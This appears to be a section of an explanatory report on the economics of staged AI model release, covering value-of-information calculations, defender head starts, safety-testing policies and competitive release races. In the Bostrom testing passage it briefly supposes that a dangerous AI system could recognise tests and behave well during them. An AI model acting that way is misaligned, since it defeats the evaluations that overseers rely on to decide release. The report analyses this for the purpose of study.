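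Under the partners-first option, the developer decides after six months whether to open the model to everyone or stop. The earlier estimates give a benefit of $4 billion and an expected loss of $0.2 billion for the partner stage, and a benefit of $10 billion and an expected loss of $1.8 billion for the half-year of general access. Suppose that by the end of the partner stage the developer has learnt k, the ratio of true expected losses to estimated ones. The table gives net values in billions of dollars.

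| k | General access in second half-year | Best choice after six months | Partner stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.8 | Continue | 4.0 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 8.2 | Continue | 3.8 | 12.0 |
| 10 | −8.0 | Stop | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the three values of k are equally likely, the average total is $9.3 billion. A developer that opened the model to everyone whatever it learnt would average $6.6 billion, so the ability to stop is worth $2.7 billion. The partner stage produces a gain at every k in the table, so it is worth starting even if the developer may have to stop.

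### What information is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing:

VOI = E[maxₐ V(a, k)] − maxₐ E[V(a, k)]

Here V(a, k) is again net value, and E is the average over the possible values of k. In the first term, the developer learns k and then picks the best option. In the second, it has to pick the same option whatever k is.

A developer that learnt k before releasing anything would publish the weights if k were 0.1, offer general access if it were 1, and seal the model if it were 10. These choices are worth $26 billion, $15 billion and nothing respectively, an average of $13.7 billion. Without knowing k, the developer's best option is partners first, which is worth $6.6 billion. Perfect information about k is therefore worth about $7.1 billion, which is the most any test of k can be worth.

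A real test is worth less than a perfect one because it makes mistakes. Suppose a test is meant to raise an alarm if k is 10 and not if k is 0.1 or 1, and it is equally accurate in both cases.

| Accuracy | Best option after silence | Best option after an alarm | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Partners first | Partners first | $0 |
| 80% | General access | Partners first | $0.7 billion |
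| 90% | General access | Sealed | $2.8 billion |
| 100% | General access | Sealed | $4.9 billion |

The 70% test provides information but is worth nothing, because no result would change the developer's decision. If the test finds nothing, the average k falls from 3.7 to 2.2, but general access is better than partners first only when the average is below 2. Even the 100% test is worth less than $7.1 billion, because it can't distinguish a k of 0.1 from a k of 1.

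Testing also takes time. If the model has to stay sealed during the test, and benefits and harms build up evenly over the year, the 90% test is worth running only if it takes less than about three and a half months, and the 80% test only if it takes less than about five weeks. A laboratory also can't measure some of what k covers, such as how many groups want to build a virus and how well health authorities would contain one.

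Information can also be worth little when one plan does well whatever the answer is. Gan compares dividing computing power among customers, capability research and safety research before and after learning how productive safety research is. Among the rules Gan tested, committing early does almost as well as waiting, unless safety research also makes the models more capable.

### Why reversible options are worth more

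In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a standard cost-benefit calculation can be biased towards irreversible choices. Suppose a government floods a valley for a dam and later learns that the valley was more valuable than the electricity. It can't undo the flooding, but if it had waited, it could have used what it learned to decide whether to build. An analyst who replaces the uncertain values with their averages, and compares building now with never building, misses the advantage of waiting, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. This advantage exists even if the government is not averse to risk.

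The next table applies the idea to three of the developer's options, again in billions of dollars. It assumes that the developer learns k after six months under each option, and that the benefits and harms of general access build up evenly.

| Option | Expected value if fixed for the year | If the developer can stop after six months | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners first | 6.6 | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| General access now | 1.5 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
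| Open weights now | −118 | −118 | 0 |

Learning k improves general access the most because that option has more harm left to prevent, but releasing to partners first is still better because it exposes fewer people to the model before the developer knows k. The developer gains nothing from learning k after publishing the weights.

Waiting for evidence can change the ranking. Suppose the analyst thinks the loss estimates are probably far too high, with a 95% chance that k is 0.1 and a 5% chance that it is 3. The average k is then about 0.25. Publishing the weights immediately is worth $20.2 billion, compared with $18.8 billion for a year of general access. The developer could also offer general access for six months and then publish only if k turns out to be 0.1. That plan is worth $21.9 billion if the benefits and harms of open weights also build up evenly.

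If the decision tree includes the second decision, it already accounts for the value of flexibility, so the analyst shouldn't add a bonus for it. Waiting can also have irreversible effects, since patients may die in the meantime.

### Training as the first stage

A developer that hasn't yet trained its model can also use backward induction to estimate the value of training. Suppose training carries an expected loss of $2 billion × k, from theft of the weights or from accidents during the run. With an average k of 3.7, that is $7.4 billion. The table shows the value of the finished model minus this loss under five assumptions, in billions of dollars and before the cost of computing power.

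| After training, the developer | Value of finished model | Value of training |
|---|---|---|
| Learns k at once and picks the best option | 13.7 | 6.3 |
| Starts with partners, learns k and stops if it is 10 | 9.3 | 1.9 |
| Uses the 80% test | 7.3 | −0.1 |
| Learns nothing and starts with partners | 6.6 | −0.8 |
| Offers general access whatever it learns | 1.5 | −5.9 |

The model and the risk of training it are the same in every row. If the computing power costs $2 billion, the run is worth the money only in the first row. So a developer can't defend training by saying it will decide about release later, unless it expects to learn something by then and act on it.

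Learning k before training would raise the expected value further, to $12.9 billion, because the developer would then not train if k were 10. Experiments on smaller models may provide some information about k, though they can miss dangers that appear only in larger ones.

### A head start for defenders

Staging can be worthwhile even if the developer learns nothing from it. In Landolt and colleagues' model, its purpose is to give defenders a better AI model than attackers have.

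The model has three players: an AI lab, a defender who fixes software, and an attacker. The lab moves first and chooses an access window of W weekly rounds. The defender gets the new AI model immediately, and the attacker gets it when the window closes and the lab releases it publicly. A window of zero is an ordinary public release. The lab can also choose an embargo, which keeps the AI model from both sides for all 48 rounds of the game.

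The defender and attacker then race over one or more software flaws. The defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. The attacker must either find the flaw and write code to exploit it, or work backwards from a patch the defender has shipped. Each player attempts one step a week. Once the attacker's code is ready, each attack does damage in proportion to the share of users who haven't installed the patch.

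The lab's payoff from a window of W rounds is:

U(W) = u(W) − c × W

Here u(W) is the defender's welfare, which counts damage from attacks as a loss and subtracts a small penalty for each step the defender takes. The lab loses c for each additional week it withholds the model. Landolt and colleagues solve the race by backward induction for every possible window and pick the window with the highest U.

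They had no direct measurements of how likely each step is to succeed in a week, so they had GPT-5.1 play a panel of five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and estimate the chances from benchmark results and developers' own reports. The panel put the weekly chance of finding a flaw at 22% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 31% for Mythos Preview, and the chance of writing an exploit at 14% and 26%. The chance of writing a patch rose less, from 24% to 31%, as did the chance of testing one, from 29% to 37%.

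A step with a 25% weekly chance of success takes four weeks on average, so these estimates imply the following average times for a single flaw, leaving out attacks based on patches:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker ready after | Patch ships after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

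Giving the model to both sides doubles the attacker's lead, from about a week and a half to three weeks, while giving it only to the defender puts the defender ahead.

With two flaws, the best window for Mythos Preview is 24 rounds, or about 168 days. The attack frequency is then 0.27, compared with 0.34 after an immediate public release. The defender's welfare rises by 3.48, where 1 is the damage from a week's attack on software that nobody has patched. The lab's payoff rises by about 2.3, which is the defender's gain minus 1.2 for withholding the model (0.05 for each of the 24 rounds).

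The evidence for having a window is stronger than the evidence for any particular length. When Landolt and colleagues varied the panel's estimates at random, some window was best in 95% of 150 trials for Mythos Preview. But the best window is only 12 rounds if there is one flaw instead of two. The weekly penalty of 0.05 isn't based on data either, and a higher penalty shortens the window.

The result also holds only if attackers can't use the new model, or an equally good one, during the window. If 50 partners each had a 1% chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%. A rival could also release a similar model first. Landolt and colleagues also assume that the defender can see how far the attacker has got with each flaw, which real defenders can't. They accept that this makes the defender too strong but argue that it doesn't affect the choice of release, because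 the protection comes from having the better model.

The argument applies best to dangers that defenders can fix in a few months. Software makers can patch a browser in that time, but a country probably can't prepare for every virus that a model might help someone design.

### A policy instead of a date

In Landolt and colleagues' model, the lab fixes the window in advance. The best plan in Bostrom's model of safety testing is a policy, meaning a rule for deciding whether to launch or keep waiting given the test results so far.

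The model starts when a developer has a system capable of superintelligence but hasn't launched it. The chance that an immediate launch would be catastrophic is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the developer considers all seven equally likely. Safety work reduces the risk quickly at first and then more slowly. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%, the developer runs a test, which a system with current risk r fails with probability r. The developer then uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the seven starting risks, multiplying each by the chance of the observed result given that starting risk and rescaling them to sum to 1.

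The average of the seven risks is 50%. Leaving aside the improvement from safety work, one pass lowers that average to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. So a single result is informative when the developer knows almost nothing. But the tests are poor at separating moderate risks. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time, and one with a 20% risk passes 80%. If the two were equally likely to begin with, five passes would raise the chance that the risk is 10% from 50% to only 64%.

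Bostrom divides time into steps of about 18 days and works backwards to find whether launching or waiting is better for each date and each set of beliefs. Under the resulting policy, developers launch early if the system repeatedly passes tests and wait longer if it fails. In most of his scenarios the average delay is short, and launch usually comes within a year or two unless the starting risk was high. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing sometimes shortens the wait and sometimes lowers the risk at launch. The gains are small in percentage terms, partly, Bostrom says, because he made the tests weak and infrequent. He adds that real tests could also help by showing researchers what to work on.

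The weakest assumption is that each test provides independent evidence. If a dangerous system can recognise tests and behave well in them, its tenth pass adds nothing to what the developer learned from the first. Bostrom also says the value of testing depends crucially on whether decision-makers are willing and able to change their decision based on the results.

For an ordinary frontier model, a policy might be to open the model to everyone after six months if testers get past the filters less than 10% of the time, and otherwise to keep it with partners and test again in a month. The test results are valuable because the release decision depends on them.

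### Learning by waiting and by using

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast a whole economy should adopt a new technology that may turn out to be harmful. Each industry can use the old technology or a new one that improves faster. If a disaster reveals that the new technology is harmful, some industries that adopted it can't switch back.

In their numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being harmful, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. When it arrives, half the industries using the technology can't switch back, and the yearly damage in each of them is one to five times what the industry produces. Each year without a disaster is mild evidence of safety, so the chance that the technology is harmful falls to about 8% after 20 such years and about 3% after 40.

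The best plan is to let the least dangerous industries adopt first and the others follow as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, but almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because the damage grows with the technology's power, while the long-run gains become so large that a short delay hardly reduces them. This holds only when the damage exceeds what the technology produces. When the damage is small, faster progress favours faster adoption.

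Private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman consider taxing each use according to its danger, which works in theory but requires detailed knowledge of every industry. A simpler rule would let low-risk industries use the technology freely and make high-risk ones wait. For an AI model, this means staging the release by use as well as by user. A developer could let anyone use the model to draft letters while barring it from running power stations.

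The 40- and 60-year figures are for a whole economy and don't apply to a single AI model. The example also assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast whether one industry uses the technology or all of them do. If they learn mainly from use, banning use prevents the learning that would justify lifting the ban. Gan cites work by the economist Joshua Gans in which learning from adoption generally favours adopting faster.

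Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. Using a technology more widely reveals its effects but may cause irreversible harm, while waiting is safe but postpones the benefits. They recommend a limit on how far a company can expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. In their model, this gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or how much harm to others it ignores. A company with private reasons to go slower can do so, which keeps open the option of stopping. The regulator still needs its own estimate of the harms and benefits to set the limit.

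### When competitors release first

A developer that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) models two companies whose AI systems get better and safer over time, but at a slowing rate. The company that releases first gets the larger share of the market. Each would like to wait but also wants to release just before the other, which pushes both towards an early date.

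In Qi's main example the first company to release gets 70% of the market. Time is in arbitrary units:

| Who chooses | Release time |
|---|---|
| Two competing companies | 0.38 |
| One company without a competitor | 2.40 |
| A planner who also counts harm to society | 2.64 |

Nearly 90% of the gap between 0.38 and 2.64 comes from companies racing to release first, and the rest from their ignoring harm to others. A tax equal to the harm moves the competing companies only from 0.38 to 0.78. A minimum safety standard works better in the model because neither company can gain by releasing before it meets the standard.

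Qi assumes that a better model is always a safer one. This is often false for frontier AI, since a more capable model can do more harm, and developers may spend extra time on capability instead of safety. Qi calls the paper preliminary.

Qi also argues that a compulsory waiting period would backfire if companies had to freeze their models during it, because they would submit their models earlier and less finished. This doesn't follow from the paper's own profit formula. The wait reduces the profits of the first and second company by the same proportion, so it gives neither a new reason to hurry. Both would submit at 0.38, and users would get the same models later. Freezing the model still has a drawback, because the developer can't use the wait to make it safer.

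The same competition weakens staged release. Qi argues, with only a sketch of a proof, that companies shorten the limited stage when being first is worth more. A partner stage can therefore be worthwhile for society but not for the company running it.

Competition doesn't always lead to a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, where a disaster would permanently end the profits of both. When the risk of disaster is low, both race. When it is high, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up, even without a regulator. At intermediate risk, either racing or pausing can sustain itself. Pausing is harder to sustain when companies can hide what their internal models can do, because a company can build a large lead before its rival notices.

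This restraint comes from the companies' fear for their own profits. A catastrophe that killed a million people might leave one or both companies in business, so the risk of one would give them less reason to slow down than the death toll warrants.

A company's decision to stop can also depend on whether it trusts its rival to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies companies that can't restart after stopping. Each would stop if the other did, but both may continue until disaster if each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, or thinks the other may never stop. Better monitoring usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can at first make things worse, because each company prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

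### When staging fails

The partner stage was worth $9.3 billion because the developer learnt k in time and acted on it. But a partner stage can miss harms that appear only when many people use a model. If a harm affects one user in a million each month, and 10,000 people take part in a six-month partner stage, there is a 94% chance that it affects none of them. With 100 million users, it would affect about 100 people a month. A partner stage can also miss dangers from misuse, because trusted partners aren't trying to build viruses, and their good behaviour is no evidence that the filters would stop someone who was. The developer has to pay testers to imitate attackers, and should widen access in several steps instead of going from a few partners to everyone.

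A leak of the weights would end the developer's ability to stop. Suppose a theft early in the year did as much harm as publishing the weights, which has an expected loss of $40 billion × 3.7, or $148 billion. If the partner stage raised the chance of theft by 1.8 percentage points, it would lose its $2.7 billion advantage from being able to stop. The increase may be much smaller if partners use the model through the developer's servers, because they never hold the weights. It would be harder to keep small if partners insisted on running the model on their own computers.

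Staging also fails if safe and dangerous models produce nearly the same results. If 99% of safe models and 95% of dangerous ones pass a test, a pass lowers a 33% chance of danger only to 32%. A developer that treats the pass as permission to expand may become more confident despite having learned almost nothing.

Finally, someone has to act on a bad result. If the developer would stop only half the time when k is 10, the value of being able to stop falls from $2.7 billion to $1.3 billion. By the end of a partner stage, customers are waiting, rivals may have released similar models, and managers can usually find a reason to call a bad result ambiguous. They can make a bad result harder to explain away by writing down, before the stage begins, which results will stop the expansion and who will decide. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results, but its customers could keep using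 GPT-6 Astra, so the decision probably cost the company less than withdrawing a model they already relied on would have.
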